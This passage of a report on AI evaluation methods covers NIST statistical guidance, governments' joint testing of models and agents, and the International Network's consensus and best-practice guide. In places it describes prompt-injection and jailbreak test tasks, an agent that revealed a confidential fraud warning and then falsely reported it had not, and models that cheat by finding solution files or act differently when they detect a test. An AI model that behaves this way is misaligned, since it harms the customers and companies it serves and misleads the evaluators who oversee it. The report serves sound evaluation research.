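On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracies but intervals of different widths. For generalized accuracy, the GLMM gave the narrowest intervals, followed by the regression-free method and then a simple average over the questions. The GLMM's extra precision depends on extra assumptions. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much wider intervals than necessary, because it treats the choice of questions as random even when the questions are fixed.

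A GLMM also separates variation between items from variation within them, which NIST calls *variance decomposition*. For a single try in the refund example, the total variance is 0.21, with 0.06 between requests and 0.15 within them. The two agents in the Princeton researchers' objection are the extreme cases. Agent A, which always solved the same 70 tasks, has only variation between tasks, while Agent B, which had a 70% chance on every task, has only variation within them.

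NIST found a milder version of this in BIG-Bench Hard. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin questions, the models' results varied less from one try to the next but more from question to question. Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer may therefore help more with the fallacies, because a model that gets a penguin question wrong once is more likely to get it wrong again.

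The item effects also estimate how difficult each question is. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers had labelled each question's difficulty, from hard undergraduate level to expert level, but these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either explanation complicates generalized accuracy, because an evaluator who uses human labels to decide which questions are "similar" may group questions that are very different for a model.

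Difficulty estimates can also help identify faulty questions. If strong models keep failing a question that weaker ones answer correctly, someone should check the answer key.

### When the margin misleads

NIST makes its claim for GLMMs on the condition that the model is "well specified", meaning that its assumptions fit the data. A common failure is to treat related items as independent. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34.

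*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested ordinary intervals on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when the problems came from many templates, but only 54% of the time when they came from few. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the usual standard error was about 3.4 points, while scores actually varied by 9.2. A correction based on an earlier pilot brought the estimate to 9.4. An evaluator who had only the ten-template test would have had little information for making that correction.

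Item difficulty may also change with the setting. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared versions of the same questions in English and other languages. Difficulty differed significantly from the English version for an average of 48% of items on MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, and for 32% on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark. A GLMM with one effect per question would miss this. Adding an effect for every combination of question and language might fix it, but only with enough data. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models in 54 languages, left out the combined effect of model, benchmark and language because that effect cannot be separated from noise with only one result per combination. Evaluators who agree to use GLMMs therefore still have to choose which effects to include.

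In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. This is a reason for caution about difficulty estimates from 22 models.

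Benchmark questions are rarely a random sample of any population. Miller calls the wider population of questions "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPQA-Diamond includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. At best, these represent other questions that would have passed the same filter. A margin for generalized accuracy accounts for the chance variation in drawing questions from that population. It doesn't measure how well the model would answer a working chemist's questions, or show whether the model memorised the benchmark during training.

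The wording of the items causes a similar problem. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that benchmark makers usually write each question in one way. Ten tries at one wording of a refund request won't show the shop how the agent handles another wording. If a second AI model does the scoring, its mistakes add further error. *ASSERT* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing AI systems, warns that the tool's intervals do not include this error.

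### Which accuracy should an evaluator report?

The arithmetic in AI 800-3 has as good a claim to scientific consensus as anything in the official methods. Other fields have used such calculations for decades, and anyone who accepts the shop's numbers and the sampling assumption has to accept the 5.4 points. But the shop can't decide from its data whether to report 5.4 or 2.4, because that depends on what it wants to know. Benchmark accuracy is enough to check whether a supplier's update has made the agent worse at the same 100 requests. To estimate how the agent will treat next month's customers, the shop needs generalized accuracy and some reason to think that next month's requests will resemble the ones it tested.

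NIST leaves this decision to the evaluator and asks only that the evaluator state it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) makes a similar argument about forecasting, that researchers should first state their *estimand*, the quantity they are trying to estimate. A standards body could require generalized accuracy in every report. That would make reports easier to compare, but the requirement would be a convention, and it would be the wrong one for a shop that is checking an update.

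Just naming the accuracy being reported would improve some official reports. In its July assessment, CAISI lists GLM-5.2's score on GPQA-Diamond as 91.4 ± 2.0 but doesn't say which accuracy the 2.0 applies to. The benchmark has 198 questions, and √(0.914 × 0.086 / 198) is 2.0 points, so the figure looks like one standard error for generalized accuracy. A reader who took it for a 95% margin would think the score about twice as precise as it is. In the same table, GPT-5.5 scores 100.0 ± 0.0 on a set of 30 mathematics problems. The uncertainty is zero because the formula uses the spread of the observed scores, and 30 perfect scores have no spread. But a model that could solve only 95% of such problems would still get 30 random ones right about one time in five.

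## What did governments learn by testing the same AI models together?

The margins of error in NIST AI 800-3 cover chance in a model's answers and in the choice of questions, but not differences between evaluators. Two evaluators may get different scores from the same model and questions, because each writes their own code and makes their own choices where the instructions are not specific.

In metrology, the science of measurement, laboratories study this problem with an *interlaboratory comparison*. A coordinator divides one uniform sample, such as a tank of water that contains some lead, and sends a bottle to each laboratory. Every laboratory measures its bottle several times by the same written method and reports its results before it sees anyone else's. The coordinator can then split the variance of a single result into two parts:

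σ²(total) = σ²(within) + σ²(between)

The "within" part is the variation among one laboratory's repeated measurements, and the "between" part is the variation among the laboratories' long-run averages. Repeating the measurement averages out only the "within" part, so a laboratory can report a tiny margin of error and still get a very different result from the others. If the coordinator knows how much lead the water contains, she can also tell which laboratories are wrong.

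Government institutes have tried something similar with AI. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count three published joint exercises by the International Network, and Singapore and South Korea have since published a joint study. Not every joint test is a comparison of this kind. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, but they ran what NIST described as "separate but complementary tests", so the results could not show how much a score depended on which institute ran the test.

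### November 2024: three institutes, one model

The institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and three public benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SQuAD2.0 (reading questions, some of which have no answer) and MMMLU (knowledge questions in 14 languages). They knew models probably already scored near the top on the first two, but wanted to practise the process.

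On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore got 89.9%, while the UK got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs, and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to the code that extracted the final answer from the model's text. After correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%, and the standard deviation among the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

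Singapore's team had reason to look for a fault because its score stood out. If all three institutes had used the same faulty code, they might have agreed on a score of about 90% and never looked for the fault.

The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The American team spent extra time on detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the others gave basic instructions. With partial credit, the scores were 82.7 ± 0.3 for the United States, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 ± 0.4 for the UK. The American team scored 9.4 points higher than the British team with the same model, a gap more than twenty times either institute's margin. Someone who saw only the British result would not have known that scores could differ this much between teams.

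Only the United States ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

### February 2025: ten languages

The second exercise focused on language. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and every Network member except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

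The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, labelling them Model A and Model B to hide which was which. The letters stand for different models in each exercise. The institutes used about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Members translated these into nine languages, though some languages got only part of the set. A third model and people at the institutes both judged whether each answer was acceptable, and the human verdict counted when the two disagreed.

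On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Other languages generally did slightly worse than English, and all stayed within roughly 10 to 15 points of it. Safeguards against jailbreaking were weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, English surprisingly did worse than other languages, and for Model B it was about 14 points below the best of them.

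Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and most results came from a single run. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different systems. This was the part most like an interlaboratory comparison. But each institute graded only one to three languages. When Japanese answers score lower than English ones, the model may be less safe in Japanese, the translation may have changed the question, or the Japanese graders may be stricter. The institutes attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. That is reassuring, but having two institutes grade some of the same answers would have been a better test.

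Translation could also invalidate a question. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers by the legal and cultural standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer measured respect for intellectual property.

### July 2025: agents that handle money and secrets

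The same nine members took part in the third exercise, which tested agents. It had two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The Network published the results on July 17, 2025, to accompany a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

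Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks. Two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email and banking functions. There were three kinds of task:

- In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a phishing message. The agent passed if it refused.
- In 38 tasks, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. The agent passed if the hidden instruction failed.
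- In 25 tasks, the request was harmless but easy to handle badly. For example, the agent might have to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. It passed if it avoided the harm or asked for clarification.

Across languages, Model A passed 46% of tasks on average (range 33 to 57%) and Model B passed 23% (range 14 to 35%). Results were slightly better in English overall, but not for every model or type of task.

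Some of the language effects look real. Kenya wrote a task in which the agent had to pose as customer service for the phone company Safaricom and ask a customer to change a mobile-money PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. Korea's team compared 239 pairs of English and Korean results. The agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 pairs, and the reverse happened in nine.

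Other differences are harder to interpret. On 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, Model A passed 31% in English, 8% in Mandarin and 100% in Kiswahili. Singapore graded the English results, Australia the Mandarin ones and Kenya the Kiswahili ones. The gap could come from the agent, the translation or the graders' different ideas of what counted as a pass. The report's figures vary even for the same English tasks. For Model B on the 25 harmless tasks, Japan's chapter gives 28% and Australia's gives 12%.

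The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. Model B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's team suspected that the model was just worse at following instructions in Farsi. Both agents often started a harmful task in Farsi but failed to finish it because they couldn't use the tools. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. France's team concluded that a single pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret, since "success" means something different in each kind of task.

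### Human graders and model judges

Two models also judged the agents' work, and the institutes compared their verdicts with human graders' verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the July results, reports an average disagreement of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. The rates varied widely by language. Where the July columns show a range, its two ends are the figures for the two judges.

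| Language | February 2025, all prompts | July 2025, fraud | July 2025, leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% or less | 12–16% | 20–34% |
| French | 8% | 10–14% | 20–34% |
| Korean | 7% | 9–16% | 25–28% |
| Mandarin | 11% | 34–45% | 52–65% |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | 30–38% | 45% |
| Hindi | Not tested | 27–44% | 25–52% |

The disagreement rates from February would have been a poor guide to those in July. Kiswahili went from one of the lowest rates to one of the highest. Japanese had the highest rate in February, at 18.9%. The models, tasks and judges had all changed, so calibrating a judge once for a language is not enough. The Mandarin figures need particular caution because they exceed 41%, the highest overall rate that Seah and colleagues report for any language. Australia's chapter attributes them partly to outputs that people could not assess, which the headline calculation excludes.

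When judges made mistakes, they were usually too lenient. In February, they tended to miss answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one prompt, the user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human grader thought the detail encouraged the user. In July, judges sometimes mistook a malicious task for a harmless one, or passed an agent that had started on a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. Verdicts could also depend on the language. When both agents carried out a fraudulent sales task in English and in Telugu, one judge correctly failed the English version but wrongly passed the Telugu one.

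The judge was plainly wrong in that last case, but the DNA answer is more debatable. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Without a measure of how often two human graders disagree in each language, a 20% disagreement with a judge could reflect a bad judge or an ambiguous rule.

### The cybersecurity strand

The UK led the cybersecurity strand, in which grading was much less open to dispute because the agent had to find hidden text called a flag. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two benchmarks. Intercode has 79 tasks and Cybench has 40 harder, professional-level ones. The institutes began with a common baseline of ten attempts per task, then varied the settings one at a time. They used a hierarchical statistical model from the same family as NIST's GLMM to separate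 the effects.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench. Most of the settings mattered less than the institutes had expected:

- *Temperature*: raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39%, while Model F was less sensitive. The report's list of key findings says the opposite, that Model F declined, and the UK AI Security Institute repeats this. The detailed analysis names Model E several times, so someone probably swapped the labels in the summary.
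- *Token limit*: this caps how much text an agent can process and produce. Doubling it from 2.5 to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. Model E hit the limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it had often been repeating itself.
- *Number of attempts*: uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others, so counting one success in ten as a solution would raise its score considerably.
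- *Prompts and tools*: neither extra instructions on reasoning nor the removal of a single tool had a significant effect. Agents that lost the Python tool, for example, ran Python from the command line.

Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable agent might benefit from the extra tokens. The 2.5 million figure therefore describes two models from 2025, and an evaluator who used it for a stronger agent could underestimate its abilities. It is safer to follow the advice to try several limits before the main test.

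The transcripts showed that faults in the tests caused some failures. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Many of those tasks were still solvable, so the percentages don't show how much the faults lowered the scores.

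### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

Singapore and South Korea studied harmless but sensitive tasks more closely because agents had struggled with them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports the final results, from June 2026. The two institutes wrote 12 office and customer-service scenarios, six each, in which nobody attacks the agent. In one, an assistant has to send meeting notes to another company without revealing that its own company is considering suing the recipient.

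Each institute then built its own system and ran all 12 scenarios ten times with each of three agents, making 720 runs in total. The institutes shared the agents, the grading criteria and a fourth model, which played the user and graded the results. They differed in their code, their tools, the way the agent talked to the simulated user and the point at which they stopped a long run. This table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for both correct work and safe handling of data:

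| Scenarios | Agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Written by Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of scores agree to within five points, which is close for two systems built independently. The scores for Korea's scenarios would be even closer if Singapore had counted the 17 runs that hit its step limit as failures instead of leaving them out. Its figures would then be 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%. The sixth pair, for Agent B on Singapore's scenarios, differs by 23 points. With 60 runs on each side, the standard error of that difference is about nine points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent's safety scores were almost identical at the two institutes, and the gap came from how often it did the job correctly.

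The combined score can also hide differences between countries' results. On Korea's scenarios, Agent C did the work fully correctly in 65% of Singapore's completed runs and 50% of Korea's.

An earlier round, published in January as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), covered 11 scenarios and went much worse. The strongest agent met every criterion in 39% of Singapore's runs but only 8% of Korea's, which the institutes attributed to differences in their set-ups. At both institutes, human graders disagreed with the model judge on 18% of safety criteria. By June the disagreement rate had fallen to 0.5% in Singapore and 4.7% in Korea. The institutes had refined the test but also changed which agents they tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better methods.

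Some findings held at both institutes. In a delivery scenario, a pushy customer asks for the names and prices of suppliers, which the agent must not reveal. Agents A and C met at least 93% of the criteria for correct work at both institutes, but only 43 to 58% of the safety criteria. Agent B met all the safety criteria at both. The exact percentages depended on the institute, but both institutes' results showed that an agent can do its job well and still leak information.

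The transcripts partly explain this. In one, an agent handling a refund wrote in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about an internal fraud warning. It told her anyway, then reported that it had not. A test that checked only the agent's own report would have passed the agent.

### How close did they come to an interlaboratory comparison?

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Repeats | Who graded |
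|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore; US alone for MMMLU | Not reported | Programs, using answer keys |
| February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each | Mostly one run | A model judge and each language's institute |
| July 2025, fraud and leaks | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | One run | Two model judges and each language's institute |
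| July 2025, cybersecurity | UK, EU and Australia | Ten attempts per task | Programs, checking for the flag |
| Singapore–Korea, 2026 | Both institutes | Ten runs per scenario | One model judge; people checked 10% |

In all the exercises, the institutes gave the same models the same tasks, but most exercises did not have several institutes run the tests independently. In the fraud strand, one institute produced the main results and nine members helped to interpret them. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the Network's only African member, progressed from grading answers to writing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it had run a model. It is therefore unknown whether Kenya's institute would have obtained the same results.

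The Singapore–Korea study comes closest to the metrologists' design, since it has independent systems and enough repeats to separate chance from differences between institutes. But two institutes give only a rough idea of how much a third's results would differ. They also used the same judge model, so any bias in it would affect both sets of scores and make the institutes appear to agree. The institutes also discussed their methods during the study, which is a good way to find mistakes but makes their agreement weaker evidence than if each had submitted its results blind. After the 2024 exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested registering experiments in advance.

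None of the exercises had a reference value either, comparable to the known amount of lead in the water, because nobody knows a language model's true ability in mathematics. Institutes could still check the scoring by circulating a fixed file of answers in which they knew exactly how many were right. Any laboratory that reported a different number would have a fault in its scoring code. Such a file could have exposed some of the errors in the 2024 exercise before anyone ran the model.

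### Did the exercises test the methods or align them?

The institutes mostly aligned their testing methods. In 2024 they corrected their code until their GSM8K scores roughly matched, and in 2025 they agreed on common settings, translation rules and grading guides. Governments need this consistency because they can't compare results if a score depends on who ran the test. But matching scores aren't necessarily accurate, since institutes that share a flawed method will get the same wrong result.

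The exercises produced evidence about validity, mostly when someone read the prompts and transcripts. That is how the institutes found the expired copyright and the wrong file name, and noticed that clumsy agents could look safe. Comparing scores between institutes would not have revealed the wrong file name, because the error would have lowered every institute's scores. Some agents' outputs also referred to being in a simulation, which makes their behaviour a less certain guide to what they would do elsewhere.

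No exercise compared test scores with what happens outside the test. Singapore and Korea tried to bring their tests closer to real use with realistic tools, believable data and a user who replies, which makes their results more plausible. An institute would need records from companies that use these agents to check whether the agents with better safety scores leak less data in real offices.

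## What have the government institutes agreed in writing, and what have they left open?

In December 2025, the International Network's members met with researchers and companies in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to discuss what makes a good evaluation. The Network published the results in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out as eight areas of consensus and five open questions.

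### Eight points of agreement

The statement presents the eight areas as a single list, but they include three kinds of rule.

| Area | What evaluators should do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Say what the test is for before building or running it | Good research in any field |
| Transparency | Report methods and reasons so that others can repeat the test | Good research in any field |
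| Quality assurance | Check the design and the results for faults, even on a small budget | Good research in any field |
| Validity | Report uncertainty and make the test resemble real use | Good research in any field |
| Model performance | Decide whether to measure the model's best or its everyday performance, and set it up to match | Specific to AI |
| Languages and cultures | Consider how the model performs across them | Specific to AI |
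| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation, and its elicitation, on its own | Communication with officials |
| Headline findings | Make them understandable to non-specialists | Communication with officials |

A chemist or psychologist who had never seen a language model would accept the first four. Long experience supports these four, but they were easy for the institutes to agree on.

The two AI-specific rules rest on testable claims, and the evidence so far supports them. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have, so an evaluator who skips elicitation could badly underestimate what a model can do. The rule on languages fits the joint tests, in which some safeguards worked less well outside English.

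The last two rules are about what officials need. They can conflict, because describing every evaluation separately adds detail that a plain headline leaves out.

The statement cites no studies for any of the eight. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre says it will use the Network to advocate for US interests as well as for good measurement science. A government can sincerely want both, but this means the members are negotiating as well as comparing evidence.

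### Five open questions

- Should an evaluation start from a *risk model*, an account of how the thing it measures could lead to harm in the world?
- What should evaluators do first when money, people and time are short?
- Which information should they share, and which should they keep back?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, meaning the products that people use, and not just the models inside them?

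Most of these open questions are about how to apply a point on the first list. The members agree most firmly on the points that commit an institute to the least. They agree that evaluators should be transparent, but not on how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model. They also agree that evaluators should test systems, but haven't yet settled how.

### The guide of July 2026

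The Network's best-practice guide turns part of this agreement into instructions for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that assess models for governments and businesses (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). It covers automated tests of language models, scored by a program or another model, and assumes that the evaluator is using an existing test.

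The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sets out much the same steps as NIST's draft. Under these steps, evaluators survey public benchmarks and reject any that are *saturated*, meaning that the best models all score too highly for the test to separate them. They version their code so they can trace each result to the exact test that produced it, and try the test on a few items before paying for a full run. If a model does the grading, they compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample.

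The guide's advice on debugging is the most specific to AI. Models may cheat, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. They may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, even if their output never mentions one. The company that hosts a model may run a cheaper, less precise version of it, so the guide suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

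The list of exclusions is long. The guide does not cover:

- red teaming
- tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them
- *propensity* evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in some way, as opposed to whether it can
- *human uplift* studies, which compare people using a model with people using, say, an internet search
- expert assessments of whether a model can do specialised work
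- building a new evaluation
- interpreting the results

The guide also has no advice on testing in several languages, although the February statement lists such testing as an area of consensus and the Network had already run two multilingual exercises.

### Agreement on the easiest kind of test

The Network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first and they are easy to repeat. Institutes can also agree on these tests most easily, because someone has already written the questions and, often, an answer key. In the earlier joint exercises, people soon disagreed when they had no answer key and had to judge whether an agent's behaviour was acceptable.

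Many of the questions that worry governments fall outside that area. Suppose an evaluator follows the guide and finds that a model answers 70% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. An official wants to know whether the model would help a novice make something dangerous, which requires an uplift study, and whether it would refuse to help, which requires red teaming. She also wants to know whether 70% is alarming, and two evaluators who followed the guide and got the same score could give her opposite answers.

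The guide warns that a decision to automate creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score. Official methods as a group could come under the same pressure. If written rules exist only for automated tests, a buyer who wants a test that follows written rules will ask for an automated one. The imbalance may be temporary, since the guide calls automated tests complementary to manual methods and UK AISI says the Network will turn next to agents.

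### Where the 70 to 80% comes from

The guide gives one well-founded rule for splitting a benchmark and one much weaker rule. The first is to tune the model on one set of items and report its score on another. This rule follows from the mathematics of picking the best of several noisy results. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 75 items, and with every prompt the model has a 50% chance of getting each item right. The best prompt will score about 61% by luck alone. Reporting that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about 11 points, because the same prompt would average 50% on new items.

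The second rule covers the size of each set, and the guide recommends two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A benchmark of 100 items would leave about 25 for the final score. If a model tries each of those once and gets half right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about 20 points either way. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the evaluator compares two models on separate sets of this size, their scores must differ by at least about 28 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

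Repeating each item more times would help only up to a point. With the shoe shop's mix of easy and hard requests, a final set of 25 requests would leave a margin of error of nearly ten points on generalized accuracy, no matter how many times the shop repeated each one.

In a footnote, the International Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters. It adds that an evaluator with a very large benchmark would not need to use 70–80% of it for tuning. Absolute size also matters for the final set, which the footnote doesn't mention, because the margin depends on the number of items and not on their share of the benchmark. The next table compares tuning on a fixed share of the benchmark with tuning on a fixed number of items, assuming 50% accuracy and one try per item and ignoring the few exploratory items.

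| Items in benchmark | Final set if it gets 25% | Margin | Final set if tuning gets 75 items | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 points | 25 | 20 points |
| 200 | 50 | 14 points | 125 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 250 | 6 points | 925 | 3 points |

Following the percentages with 1,000 items would double the margin of error for no clear benefit, unless the tuning needed 750 items. A few pages later, the guide recommends a better method, *power analysis*, which means calculating how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. An evaluator who wants a margin of ten points at 50% accuracy needs about 96 final items, whatever the size of the benchmark. If she has only 100 items in total, she should tune on very few of them or find more.

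For the three-way split, the guide refers readers to the British institute's elicitation protocol. UK AISI's post presenting that protocol gives no percentages and links to a separate checklist. It calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats some of its advice as evolving norms. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, had earlier recommended tuning agents on a separate development set, and described its recommendations as only informed guesses. The guide's percentages resemble the common machine learning practice of training a model on 70 or 80% of the data and testing it on the rest. If they come from that practice, they were meant for training a model, which takes far more examples than choosing among a few prompts.

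The numbers can still be a reasonable starting point for a beginner, which is how the guide offers them, and its main text says that the exact percentages depend on the case. But someone who turns the guide into a contract or an audit checklist may copy the figures without the caveats. An evaluator who sensibly tuned on 10% of a large benchmark could then fail the audit.

Instead of giving percentages for the split, an official text could ask evaluators to explain their choice. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of research on evaluation, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to explain how they divided their items and why that suits the objective. The Network's guide also asks for the rationale, so dropping the percentages would remove little from it.

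### Three institutes answer open questions

Alongside the guide, individual institutes published essays on three of the February questions. Each gives one institute's view and does not bind the others.

Singapore took the question of how to test systems. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, but a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing a system as its users encounter it, with the same tools, filters and memory, but isolated so that the test cannot affect live services. Evaluators should score both the result and how the system reached it. For an agent with a fixed workflow, they can check whether it used its tools in the right order. That check would mislead for a more open-ended agent, which may reach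 the goal by another route, so they should check, for example, whether it updated the right file correctly.

These tests have no universal pass mark. Singapore AISI suggests naming failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and otherwise comparing the system with its previous version, with people or with similar products. The more closely a test fits one company's chatbot, the less useful its score is for comparing that chatbot with another company's. The institute lists this problem as unsolved.

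Canada's industry department, ISED, took up the question about sharing in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The essay makes openness the default, with three exceptions: dangerous material, methods for breaking safeguards, and test items that could leak into training data. Evaluators can still share more with developers or trusted government bodies than with the public. They should also disclose any conflict of interest. According to the essay, withholding test items substantially reduces the risk of contamination only if a large proportion is withheld, and how large is still under debate.

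The Canadian essay goes further than NIST on one point by recommending confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. It defines them by what would happen with a different set of similar questions, which is what NIST calls generalized accuracy. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74 to 89%. The interval extends further below 83% than above it, which matches the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals. Applied to the 30 perfect answers that CAISI reported as 100.0 ± 0.0, the same method would give a range of about 89 to 100%.

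France's institute, INESIA, wrote the essay on limited resources. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should first ask which decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests and go deeper only where they find a signal. This is a sensible way to avoid expensive tests that nobody will use, but light tests can miss things. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of tries, 20 tries will produce no successes about 36% of the time. The essay also leaves evaluators to decide which measures to drop. The Network's guide, published the same month, still calls prioritisation an open question.

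ISED mentions a fourth post, from the safety unit of the EU's AI Office, in connection with the risks an evaluation is meant to address. No essay is devoted to the question about templates. Canada's institute says only that templates should stay flexible, because rigid ones could encourage gaming.

### Independent agreement or one text repeated?

Ten governments support the guide, but much of it comes from one draft, NIST AI 800-2. The guide's six main steps, from defining objectives to debugging, follow the first six of the draft's nine practices, in the same order and under nearly the same names. Its main text refers readers to the draft ten times. The guide has no sections on NIST's last three practices, which cover statistical analysis, sharing data and qualified claims, and its advice to report uncertainty appears in a list of common bugs.

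The sections on elicitation rely on British practice. On setting priorities, the guide cites an article in *Science* that the European Commission (2026) attributes to researchers at the EU's AI Office and Joint Research Centre. At least eleven of the 27 works in the bibliography come wholly or partly from members' governments, and Cozmin Ududec, a researcher at the British institute, co-wrote six of the others. The rest include academic papers on validity and guidance from METR and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

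This overlap is no sign of bad faith, because people who run many evaluations will write much of the literature on them. But the ten institutes' acceptance of a text that draws heavily on one member's draft shows mainly that none of them objected strongly enough to stop it. If NIST changes its draft in response to the comments it received, the Network's guide will be based on a version that NIST has replaced.

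The instruction to check a model judge against people reflects what several institutes had found in the joint tests, where model judges and human graders frequently disagreed. The guide offers no similar evidence for the 70 to 80% figure.

Researchers outside government have used *Delphi* studies, which make it easier to tell whether experts agree or are repeating one another. In these studies, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own over several rounds. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the Evals-Consensus project used a Delphi study and a public consultation to write guidance on building, using and reporting evaluations. A Delphi study can record what each participant thought before hearing from the others, and neither the Network's statement nor its guide contains such a record. The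 study still collects opinions, however, and experts who have read the same papers may share the same mistakes.

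## What does the EU code of practice require of a model evaluation?

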